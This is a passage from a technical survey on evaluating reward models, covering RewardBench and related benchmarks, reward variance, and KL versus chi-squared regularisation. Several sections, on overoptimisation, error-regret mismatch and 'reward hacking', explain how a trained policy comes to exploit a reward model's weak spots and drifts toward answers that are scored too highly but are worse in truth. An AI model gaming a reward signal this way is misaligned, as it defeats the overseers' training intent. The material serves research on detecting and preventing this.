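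Parts of the benchmark soon became too easy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models. All of them scored 90% to 95% on Chat, so the category barely distinguished them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined a pool of public models whose overall scores ran from 47.8 to 95.0.

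Two other benchmarks from 2024, RM-Bench and RMB, changed the answers or the labels. Yantao Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench from right and wrong GPT-4o answers, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Some comparisons therefore pair a concise right answer with a detailed, formatted wrong one. *RightDiff* (2026) still uses both RewardBench and RM-Bench to evaluate reward models. RMB, by Enyu Zhou and colleagues, takes its prompts from real chatbot conversations and its preferences from an LLM judge, so an RMB score partly measures agreement with that judge.

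RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues published in 2025, gives the reward model one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives only 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions from real chatbot users, and none overlap with 20 common test sets for language models. The last column shows the results of the highest-scoring model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B:

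| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | They reach a wrong result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should refuse, for example | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
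| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but several other answers are right | 81.2 |

This model averaged 84.1. The best LLM judge, a 72-billion-parameter model from Contextual AI, scored 82.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5. These results are from 2025, and newer judges may do better. The six domains count equally, so the 160 instruction-following prompts affect the average as much as the 495 focus prompts. This gives the average a margin of error of about 2 points, as large as the gap between the top two models.

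Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, but much of that drop could come from the change in format from one wrong answer to three. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would rank the correct answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

How the wrong answers were made also affects a benchmark's difficulty. For the factuality domain, Malik and colleagues used both errors that models made naturally and errors that the system prompt had asked for. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. A benchmark with only prompted errors would therefore overstate how well a reward model catches the policy's own mistakes.

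### The test of equally good answers

The Ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The score gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the spread among the right ones.

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6, "blue" 4.2 and "brown" 3.9. It passes the first test because "brown" comes last, but fails the second because the correct answers are spread over 0.8 points while only 0.3 points separate "blue" from "brown". Best-of-four would return "red", which is correct. But in GRPO, the four advantages would be +1.39, +0.42, −0.54 and −1.27. Training would make "blue" less likely even though it is correct, and would push the policy towards always answering "red".

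### What a RewardBench 2 score predicts

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-16 results. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had been through only the first stage of post-training. The prompts came from seven test sets covering maths, code, factual questions, instruction following, general reasoning and chat. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of their picks.

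The correlation of 0.87 comes from a favourable case, because Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak policy on purpose. With stronger policies, more of the 16 answers were already right, so the choice of reward model mattered less and the results gave a weaker signal. A team with a strong policy would probably see a lower correlation.

They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models and evaluated it on nine test sets. Before training, it averaged 54.1. Twelve of the reward models came from the policy's own lineage, meaning the Tulu 3 family, and had learned from the Tulu preference data, whose prompts resemble those in the PPO runs. Three of these twelve were deliberately bad models trained on flipped preferences. The other five differed from the policy in lineage or training prompts:

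| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same lineage, flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, other prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

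Benchmark scores for the nine matched models varied by almost 19 points, but this made practically no difference to the trained policy. The lowest-scoring of the nine, at 49.8, produced a better policy than the highest-scoring. The three models of a different lineage, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results of all 17 models. But with PPO, they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the matched models.

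Differences in training data do not explain this gap. Malik and colleagues trained one Tulu-based and two Llama-based reward models on the same combined preference data with the same learning rate for one epoch. The Tulu-based model scored 68.0 on the benchmark, and the policy optimised against it reached 60.4. The Llama-based models scored higher on the benchmark, at 72.6 and 72.1, but their policies reached only 54.5 and 55.8. Both families come from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training, so a reward model can be a poor match for a policy even when the two share a base model.

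The experiment used only one starting policy and one other lineage, so it does not show how large the effect is for other models. However, Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a smaller KL penalty and found the same gap. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of using the published reward model directly.

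### Why one score can serve selection and fail training

Best-of-16 is almost the same task as the benchmark, because in both the reward model scores several finished answers and the right one should score highest. In PPO, by contrast, the reward model scores thousands of batches while the policy changes.

Random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons. Suppose one reward model scores the better of two ways of answering higher in 60% of comparisons, and another does so in 70%. Over 100 independent comparisons, most will favour the better way about 97% of the time with the first model and nearly always with the second. Both models would push the policy in the same direction, but at different speeds. This may be why the nine matched models did equally well.

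Malik and colleagues reported PPO results from the best intermediate checkpoint of runs with several settings, which may also hide differences between reward models. If one reward model made the policy worse late in training and another did not, their best checkpoints could still look the same. A team that trains for a fixed number of steps would see the decline.

The Llama-based reward models scored the starting policy's answers well enough to pick the best ones in best-of-16, so their problems in PPO must come from something that best-of-16 does not test. They may have scored the new answers that the policy wrote during training inaccurately. It may also be that the sizes of their score differences, which best-of-n ignores, were unsuitable for PPO.

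Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank answers from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do. This preference might steer a policy towards another model's style, but they did not test whether it caused the poor PPO results.

Switching to another benchmark would not have helped. Across the same 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 to 0.97. The Llama-based models that did poorly in PPO scored high on all of these benchmarks.

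### Preference Proxy Evaluations

LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. One part contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 chatbots, with the preferences of the people who asked the questions. The other contains 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, and 32 responses to each prompt.

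LMArena trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine reward models to find out which statistics predict training results. Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model chose pairs of preferred and rejected answers. LMArena then trained Llama on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). People voted on the resulting models' answers in 12,190 blind comparisons.

Pairwise accuracy on the human preferences predicted the votes best. The Spearman and Kendall correlations between a reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots and people's ranking barely predicted them. In LMArena's published results for hard prompts, the final rating had a correlation across the nine reward models of 0.71 with accuracy and −0.05 with the Spearman figure.

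Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranked the chatbots on hard prompts with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but it agreed with people on only 56.6% of individual pairs, the lowest accuracy in the table. A baseline that favours longer answers reached 59.8%, which was also higher than the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model. Skywork's ranking averaged over thousands of answers, which removed most of its errors, whereas DPO learned from its individual choices.

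LMArena also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted results better than its average score. The highest correlation for accuracy, 0.80, came from using a low quantile of the category scores. LMArena suggests that the policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This is plausible, but with only nine models, a measured correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.96, and LMArena picked this statistic after trying many.

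The ratings were close together. The untrained model was rated 1178, and four of the nine trained models were rated between 1172 and 1176, though the margins of error are about 10 points. DPO used only answers from the original model, so the experiment did not test how the reward models would score a policy that keeps changing.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

To control the differences between reward models, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten of them from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels each time. Each model served in turn as the gold evaluator for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they calculated

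(gold score after optimising the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimising the gold evaluator − starting gold score)

If the policy scores 2.0 before training, 3.0 after training on the proxy and 4.0 after training directly on the gold evaluator, the result is 0.5.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. With a gold evaluator trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n optimisation increased, but with 15% of the evaluator's labels flipped, it eventually fell for nearly all proxies.

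Wen and colleagues also changed the test set to see what would make accuracy a better predictor of results. Accuracy on one kind of prompt predicted best-of-n results on that kind fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61 for maths, but the maths correlation for PPO was only 0.15. Rewording the prompts hardly affected how well accuracy predicted best-of-n results, but the more they reworded, the worse accuracy predicted PPO results.

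Best-of-n results were easiest to predict from pairs of a middling and a poor answer, while PPO results were easiest to predict from pairs of a very good and a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to be accurate among better answers.

Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With the same number of human comparisons, the extra answers helped for best-of-n but brought no clear benefit for PPO.

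### Benchmarks that track overoptimisation

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 ways of building a maths benchmark. The researchers first measured how much overoptimisation occurred when they used each of 14 open reward models to pick from up to 1,024 answers. For each model, they fitted one curve to its scores and another to the true reward, such as whether the picked answer was correct. The degree of overoptimisation is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true reward curve, so 0 means the curves coincide.

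Measuring this takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for a cheaper benchmark that would predict it. The table shows the share of the variation in overoptimisation that each design explained (r²), for answers from two policies:

| Right answers | Wrong answers | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
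| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, in three styles | One, in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first design, which RewardBench uses for maths, predicted practically nothing. RewardBench's human solutions average 219 tokens, while its machine-written ones average 407, so a reward model can score well by using length or style. The third design, which resembles RM-Bench, removes the difference in style, but all its answers are versions of the same two solutions. The designs that worked best used several answers from different models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* likewise found that comparing one right solution with many wrong ones predicted the results of optimised policies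 much better than RewardBench did.

The benchmark design that best predicted overoptimisation wasn't the best at predicting PPO results. It explained almost 90% of the variation in overoptimisation but 74% of the variation in PPO results, where another design explained 83%. Kim and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, but with 14 models the difference between 74% and 83% could easily be due to chance.

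They also tried their approach on nine reward models for code and safety. It predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. For safety, RM-Bench scores correlated strongly and negatively with the results, but the r² for their approach was not statistically significant.

### Six models and a personalised benchmark

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can tell what an individual user wants. They had Gemini 3 Flash write two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that addressed the user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both answers high marks for general quality, although the ones that avoided the criteria were somewhat less helpful. The best accuracy in any domain was 75.9%. The reward models did not see the user's history in the main test, so they had to rely on preferences that many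 people share.

Ma and colleagues then used six of the reward models for best-of-16 and PPO with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. An LLM judge with access to the personal criteria scored the results. The Spearman correlation between these scores and the benchmark ranking was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Both correlations were higher than those for two older personalised benchmarks, but with six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be distinguishable from chance. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest benchmark accuracy but came second in both tests.

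The paper calls the benchmark a faithful predictor and cites narrow margins of error for each reward model's accuracy, based on roughly a thousand pairs per domain. Having that many pairs makes each model's accuracy more certain, but not the relationship between accuracy and results across the six models. The paper also reports NDCG values above 0.91, but NDCG gives most weight to the top of a ranking. InternLM2-7B came first on the benchmark and in both tests, which alone guarantees an NDCG of about 0.90, whatever the order of the other five models.

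The PPO results were also erratic. Training against two of the six reward models lowered the policy's average score, and training against another raised its score in one domain but reduced it almost to zero in a second. Ma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which may have contributed. These failures would have been very hard to predict from a static benchmark.

### Why the studies disagree

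| Study | Reward models | How they differed | Use | Agreement with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Base model, data and settings | Best-of-16 | Correlation 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | The same, with some flipped labels | PPO | No clear relation among good models |
| LMArena | 9 | Popular released models | DPO | Correlation up to 0.80 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Share of flipped labels | Best-of-n, PPO | Spearman 0.75, 0.61 |
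| Kim and colleagues | 14 | Released maths models | PPO | r² up to 0.83 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Two model families | Best-of-16, PPO | Spearman 0.26, 0.37 |

Much of the disagreement comes from which reward models the researchers compared. Across all 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, the correlation between benchmark scores and final results is 0.72. Without the three models trained on flipped preferences, it is −0.72, because the high-scoring Llama-based models then have the most influence on it. For best-of-16, removing the same three models lowers the correlation from 0.91 to 0.65. A few terrible reward models can therefore make a benchmark look useful for training when it cannot rank the ones a team would seriously consider.

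The number of models also affects how strong the evidence is. If the 113 reward models were independent, their correlation of 0.87 would have a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.91. Many share a base model or training data, so the interval should be wider, but they still provide much stronger evidence than six or nine models.

The studies also differ in how closely the benchmark resembles the eventual use. Wen and colleagues used the same prompts to test their reward models and to optimise against them, and the reward models all came from the same model as the policy. Kim and colleagues built their benchmark from the same 500 maths problems on which they measured overoptimisation. Results from these closely matched tests may not carry over to a general benchmark and a policy derived from a different model.

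Public benchmarks are good for rejecting bad reward models and for shortlisting candidates for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, a difference of a few points between two decent reward models is very weak evidence of which will give better results, and lineage should be considered before benchmark scores.

### Building a private test set

A private test set can use the team's own prompts and policy, and nobody outside can tune a reward model to it. Malik and colleagues suspect that some reward models were tuned to the original RewardBench, because scores on it and RewardBench 2 agreed less for outside models than for their own.

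The team should draw the prompts from the same mix it will use for training or selection, and keep them out of the training data. Suppose it samples eight answers from the current policy for each of 400 prompts and labels all 3,200 answers. Some prompts will have only right answers and others only wrong ones. These prompts cannot show whether the reward model prefers right answers to wrong ones, but the right answers to a single prompt can test how it handles ties. If 300 prompts have both right and wrong answers, and the reward model scores a right answer highest on 70% of them, the margin of error is about 5 points.

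On-policy answers contain the mistakes the policy actually makes, but they are not enough on their own. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a test set of answers from the policy's own model predicted PPO results slightly better than the original RewardBench answers did (a Spearman correlation of 0.65 versus 0.61), but predicted best-of-n results less well (0.64 versus 0.75). A test set for a reward model used in training should also include answers from a few other models and from a short trial run, because the policy's answers will change during training. The set also needs enough very good answers to show whether the reward model can still tell them from middling ones.

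Before using a set of preference pairs, the team should measure how often always picking the longer answer, or always picking the shorter one, gives the right result. If either rule gets 65% of pairs right, a reward model that gets 68% may have learned little else. The team can then replace some pairs with ones whose two answers are similar in length. It should also report accuracy separately for each kind of prompt, because a good average can hide a category in which the policy could learn to exploit the reward model.

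Labelling more random pairs is a slow way to separate two similar reward models, because they will agree on most of them. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) proposes searching a large unlabelled pool for the pairs on which the two models disagree most. When the models strongly prefer opposite answers, one human label counts against one of them. These pairs are unusual by design, so they help to choose between the two models but do not show how accurate either is on ordinary answers.

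For reinforcement learning, the last step is to train briefly with each of the two or three best candidates and have people compare the resulting policies. A short run can reveal a mismatch like the one with the Llama-based models, which none of these studies detected using fixed sets of answers.

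## Why accuracy alone does not settle how training will go

A reward model that does well on a fixed test set can still fail in reinforcement learning in two ways. Training may be very slow, because the answers the policy usually produces all get nearly the same score. Or the policy may change quickly but get worse, because it moves towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### Why nearly equal scores make training slow

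Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain slow training through reward variance, which measures how much scores differ among a policy's own answers to one prompt. If the policy writes answer y with probability π(y) and the reward model scores it r(y), then

reward variance = Σ π(y) × (r(y) − average score)²

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can have any combination of accuracy and reward variance.

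Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, make answers more likely if they score above the policy's average. In the simplest case, each answer has its own parameter, called a logit, which sets its probability. One update then changes the logit by

step size × probability of the answer × (score − average score)

If all the likely answers score close to the average, their logits hardly move. An unlikely answer may score far above the average, but its low probability makes its update small too.

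Razin and colleagues prove a limit on how fast training can go. The training time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If reward variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times as long. This bound applies to true quality as well as to the score, with or without a KL penalty. Because it is a minimum, high reward variance does not guarantee fast progress.

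### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1. A "narrow" reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, so it ranks every pair correctly. A "wide" one scores them 0.1, 0 and 1, so it gets A and B the wrong way round and has a pairwise accuracy of 67%. The table shows the effect of one update with a step size of 10 on two different policies:

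| Probabilities of A, B, C | Reward model | Standard deviation of scores | Correlation with true quality | Average quality before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10% | Narrow | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.300, then 0.307 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | Wide | 0.287 | 0.58 | 0.300, then 0.408 |
| 50%, 49.9%, 0.1% | Narrow | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.251, then 0.257 |
| 50%, 49.9%, 0.1% | Wide | 0.058 | −0.80 | 0.251, then 0.189 |

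For the policy that writes C 10% of the time, the wide model is much better. The narrow model would need about 17 updates to achieve the same gain. Its reward variance is about 1,900 times lower, so the theorem's minimum time is about 12 times as long.

If the policy almost never writes C, training against the wide model makes it worse. The update then depends almost entirely on the scores of A and B, and the wide model ranks those two in the wrong order. Training against the narrow model is slow here too, but it improves the policy.

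Razin and colleagues prove general versions of both results. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes progress arbitrarily slow, while an inaccurate one that ranks nearly all pairs wrongly makes it fast. The inaccurate model works quickly as long as it scores one very good answer far above all the others and the policy already has a reasonable chance of writing that answer. They also construct two reward models and two groups of equally good policies, where each reward model works quickly for one group and arbitrarily slowly for the other.

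In best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best candidate, however small the score differences are.

### Tests on language models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with the reward model ArmoRM as the gold evaluator. They trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The share of prompts with on-policy answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and the other prompts had answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth reward model by taking ArmoRM's own scores and dividing them by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This left the order of the answers unchanged but nearly eliminated the differences between them. The table shows three of the five trained models, the shrunken one and ArmoRM itself:

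| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 100% on-policy prompts | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained with 50% on-policy prompts | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained with 0% on-policy prompts | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunken on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

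They then trained the policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The gold score rose much more slowly with the shrunken model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models raised the gold score faster than ArmoRM did. With longer training, the gains from the trained models levelled off sooner, and the gold score could fall.

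Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the training score after one epoch, and 0.83 with the rise in the gold score. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in the gold score. The average of reward variance and accuracy predicted the rise in the gold score best, with a correlation of 0.94.

With six models, a measured correlation of 0.83 between reward variance and quality improvement is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.07 to 0.98. When Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation fell to 0.41 with the setup otherwise unchanged, 0.26 when they prepared the policy on different data, and 0.39 with a different gold evaluator. The correlation between reward variance and the rise in training score stayed between 0.66 and 0.94. Reward variance is therefore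 a fairly good guide to how fast the training score will rise, but a weaker guide to how much quality will improve.

In a test of four public reward models on six policies, RM-Gemma-2B always had the highest reward variance and produced the largest rise in its own score, even though it was the least accurate. It ranked 64% to 68% of the policies' answer pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the other three. With one version of Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Gemma-2B raised its own score by 0.90 and the gold score by 0.27, while RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised its own score by less (0.74) but the gold score by more (0.32).

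The evidence that different policies need different reward models is mixed. The best reward model varied among the three policies with about 1 billion parameters, but GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best for all three policies with about 3 billion. For one of those three, its lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

### What the theorems leave out, and how scaling matters

The result on minimum training time applies to language models in general, but the results comparing two reward models assume that each answer has its own logit. In a real network, answers share parameters, so rewarding one polite answer makes other polite answers more likely too. All the theorems also assume exact gradients and extremely small steps. In practice, the gradient is estimated from a few sampled answers, so even an excellent answer contributes nothing directly if it is never sampled.

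The results also depend on how a team scales the scores. Razin and colleagues divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over all prompts pooled. On this scale, average reward variance is the share of total score variance that lies within prompts. For ArmoRM, that share was only 26%, so the standard deviation mostly reflected differences between prompts. Dividing by it left small differences between answers to the same prompt, and RLOO learns only from these. ArmoRM's slow start may therefore be partly due to this scaling.

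In another test, they divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance within prompts. This gives all the models the same average variance, so the theorem's minimum time is the same for each. The original variances still had a correlation of 0.94 with the rise in the training score, so something else must explain part of the pattern. One possible reason is that the shrunken model has almost no variance on half of its prompts, and dividing all its scores by the same number cannot fix that.

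With exact scores, GRPO would remove most of the narrow model's disadvantage, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group of answers. The GRPO runs that Razin and colleagues report do not test this, because they used only the four public reward models. GRPO would also magnify any noise in the narrow model's close scores.

Multiplying all scores by 10 would raise reward variance a hundredfold, but in a simple gradient update this is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 10 and dividing the KL penalty by 10. In preliminary tests, such scaling did not change the trends.

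Choosing different prompts may help more. *MMR1* (2025) proves for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, that the expected improvement in training reward on a prompt is at least proportional to the variance of that reward, and uses this to select training prompts. Because the theorem only covers the training reward, the method can also favour prompts on which the reward model confidently prefers bad answers.

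### When training stops at mediocre answers

Training can stall even when reward variance is high at the start. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that writes mediocre answers much more often than excellent ones. The mediocre answers score above average, so training makes them more likely. Once the policy writes little else, reward variance is close to zero and progress nearly stops.

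An error in the reward model can speed up training. In a simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy first moved to the mediocre answer and got stuck there for a while, longer if the best answer was rarer at the start. When the researchers introduced an error by changing the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

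They found a similar effect when training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. If the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could make it learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. But partial credit worked better in some other cases.

### Low error before training, high regret after it

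Reward variance cannot show whether training will move the policy in the right direction. A reward model may be accurate on the answers used to test it but wrong about the ones the policy learns to write. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) call this an error-regret mismatch, where regret is the true quality of a good comparison policy minus that of the policy training produces. They prove that sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow high regret.

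Suppose ordinary answers have a true quality of 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. One answer in 10,000 is worthless, with a true quality of 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. The mean squared error is 0.0001, so the root-mean-square error is 0.01. If training leads the policy to write worthless answers half the time, the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while true quality falls to 0.25.

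Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, relate error to regret through the coverage coefficient:

C = average of π(y) / π_ref(y) over answers y from policy π

Here π_ref is the reference model. C is 1 if the two policies are identical, and it is large if π often writes answers that the reference model rarely does. The average size of the scoring error on π's answers is at most

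√(C × mean squared error on the reference model's answers)

In the example, C is about 2,500, so the limit is √(2,500 × 0.0001), or 0.5. The actual average error is also 0.5, because half the answers have an error of 1.

Low error is therefore enough only if the policy stays close to answers that the reference model often generates. Huang and colleagues also prove that missing coverage limits every method that selects answers using only the reference model and an imperfect reward model. In some cases, any such method has a regret of at least a quarter of √(C × mean squared error) relative to a comparison policy with coverage coefficient C. Their result applies to answer selection rather than training, but coverage has a similar role in theories of training on fixed preference data.

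### What regularisation can guarantee

A KL penalty may not keep the policy near familiar answers. In the example, worthless answers score 0.5 higher than ordinary ones. If β is 0.05, the ideal KL-penalised policy multiplies the probability of worthless answers relative to ordinary ones by exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000. It produces worthless answers 69% of the time, and true quality falls to 0.16.

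A penalty on the χ² divergence, which is based on C − 1 (Huang and colleagues use half of it), limits rare answers more tightly than the KL penalty does. With β again at 0.05, the ideal policy writes worthless answers only 11 times as often as the reference model, or 0.11% of the time. The increase grows linearly with the score difference, whereas under the KL penalty it can grow exponentially.

With a suitable β, the χ² penalty keeps regret below a constant times √(C × mean squared error), where C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, so the guarantee is useful only when the comparison policy mostly writes answers that the reference model writes fairly often. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) developed this approach for training. According to Huang and colleagues, that paper also showed that in some cases no strength of KL penalty gives the same guarantee.

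The same β is not equally strict in both penalties. Raising β to 0.1 in the KL penalty would reduce worthless answers to about 1.5%. The χ² penalty also holds back rare, excellent answers, because it relies only on the scores. The best β depends on the coverage and the error, which a team usually does not know.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from the correlation r between scores and true quality on the reference policy's answers. With both gains measured in standard deviations,

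gain in true quality ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where χ² is C − 1. The gain in score can never exceed √χ², so the guarantee is positive only if training achieves more than √(1 − r²) of the largest score gain possible at that divergence. Training does not change the prompts, so a team can subtract each prompt's averages first and use the within-prompt correlation. For a correlation of 0.27, like GPT-5's in the best-of-n audit, training would have to achieve 96% of the largest possible gain. For GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.70, it would be 71%. Training that falls short may still improve the policy, but the theorem does not guarantee it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this work with a training objective that maximises a pessimistic estimate of the true gain.

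Laidlaw and colleagues also trained language models against a small reward model, using a larger one as the gold evaluator. The starting policy had a gold score of 16.37. After training, the score fell to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.81 with the best KL setting and 16.94 with the best χ² setting. The penalties clearly prevented a collapse, but the difference between KL and χ² is smaller than the variation between KL runs. They also chose these settings with the gold evaluator, and a team without one would have to label answers to do the same.

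### When rare errors have time to matter

A rare scoring error may never matter in a limited training run. Shang and colleagues prove that two reward models lead to nearly the same policy if they differ only on sufficiently unlikely answers. In the simple update rule above, each answer's effect is proportional to its probability, so an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has very little influence at first.

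The theorem's upper limit on the probability shrinks exponentially with training time. With typical values for the theorem's other quantities, the limit is about one in 2.2 million for one unit of time and one in 49 billion for two. These limits are probably far stricter than necessary, but they show why the result does not contradict the example of the worthless answers. Training would eventually reach the ideal KL-penalised policy, but a short run may stop long before that.

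A policy can pick up a reward model's errors faster when those errors share a feature. If the reward model overrates a confident tone, the policy can learn that tone from many different answers, because confident answers may be common as a group even if each one is extremely rare.

### Measurements that warn of each failure

To check for slow training, a team can sample 10 answers from the current policy for each of 500 prompts, as Razin and colleagues did, and calculate the reward variance for each prompt. This requires no reference labels. The team should scale the scores as it will in training, and report both the average variance and the share of prompts with almost none. If it uses an LLM judge, the team should also have the judge score some answers twice. If the variance within prompts is 4 but repeated scores of the same answer have a variance of 3, only 1 reflects differences between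 answers.

To check the direction of training, the team needs reference labels for some of these answers. If training shifts probability slightly towards higher-scoring answers, by multiplying each probability by exp(b × score) with a small b, true quality initially changes in proportion to

within-prompt correlation × standard deviation of scores × standard deviation of true quality

In the three-answer example, this product is 0.002 for the narrow model and 0.055 for the wide one when the policy writes C 10% of the time. When the policy almost never writes C, the wide model's product is −0.012. A low product caused by a small standard deviation of scores is a sign that training will be slow, while a negative correlation is a sign that the policy will get worse.

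Shang and colleagues tried to improve ordinary accuracy by ignoring ranking errors when all the rejected answers score below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to reinforce those answers. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. This is consistent with the weak link between benchmark scores and PPO results among good reward models.

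Measurements on the starting policy also miss answers that it hardly ever writes. A flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 5,000. The team should repeat both measurements after a short training run, and compare the change in average score with the change in average label on the same prompts. If neither has moved much and reward variance is low, the scores are probably too close together. If the score has risen but the labels have fallen, training is making the answers worse.

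## Testing a judge for wrong answers it accepts

Training against a judge reinforces bad answers the judge scores too highly, so a team should measure these errors separately. For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the earlier kappa example, this rate was 60%, but raw agreement was still 82% because most of the answers were good.

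*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with exactly these rates would still be right 91% of the time.

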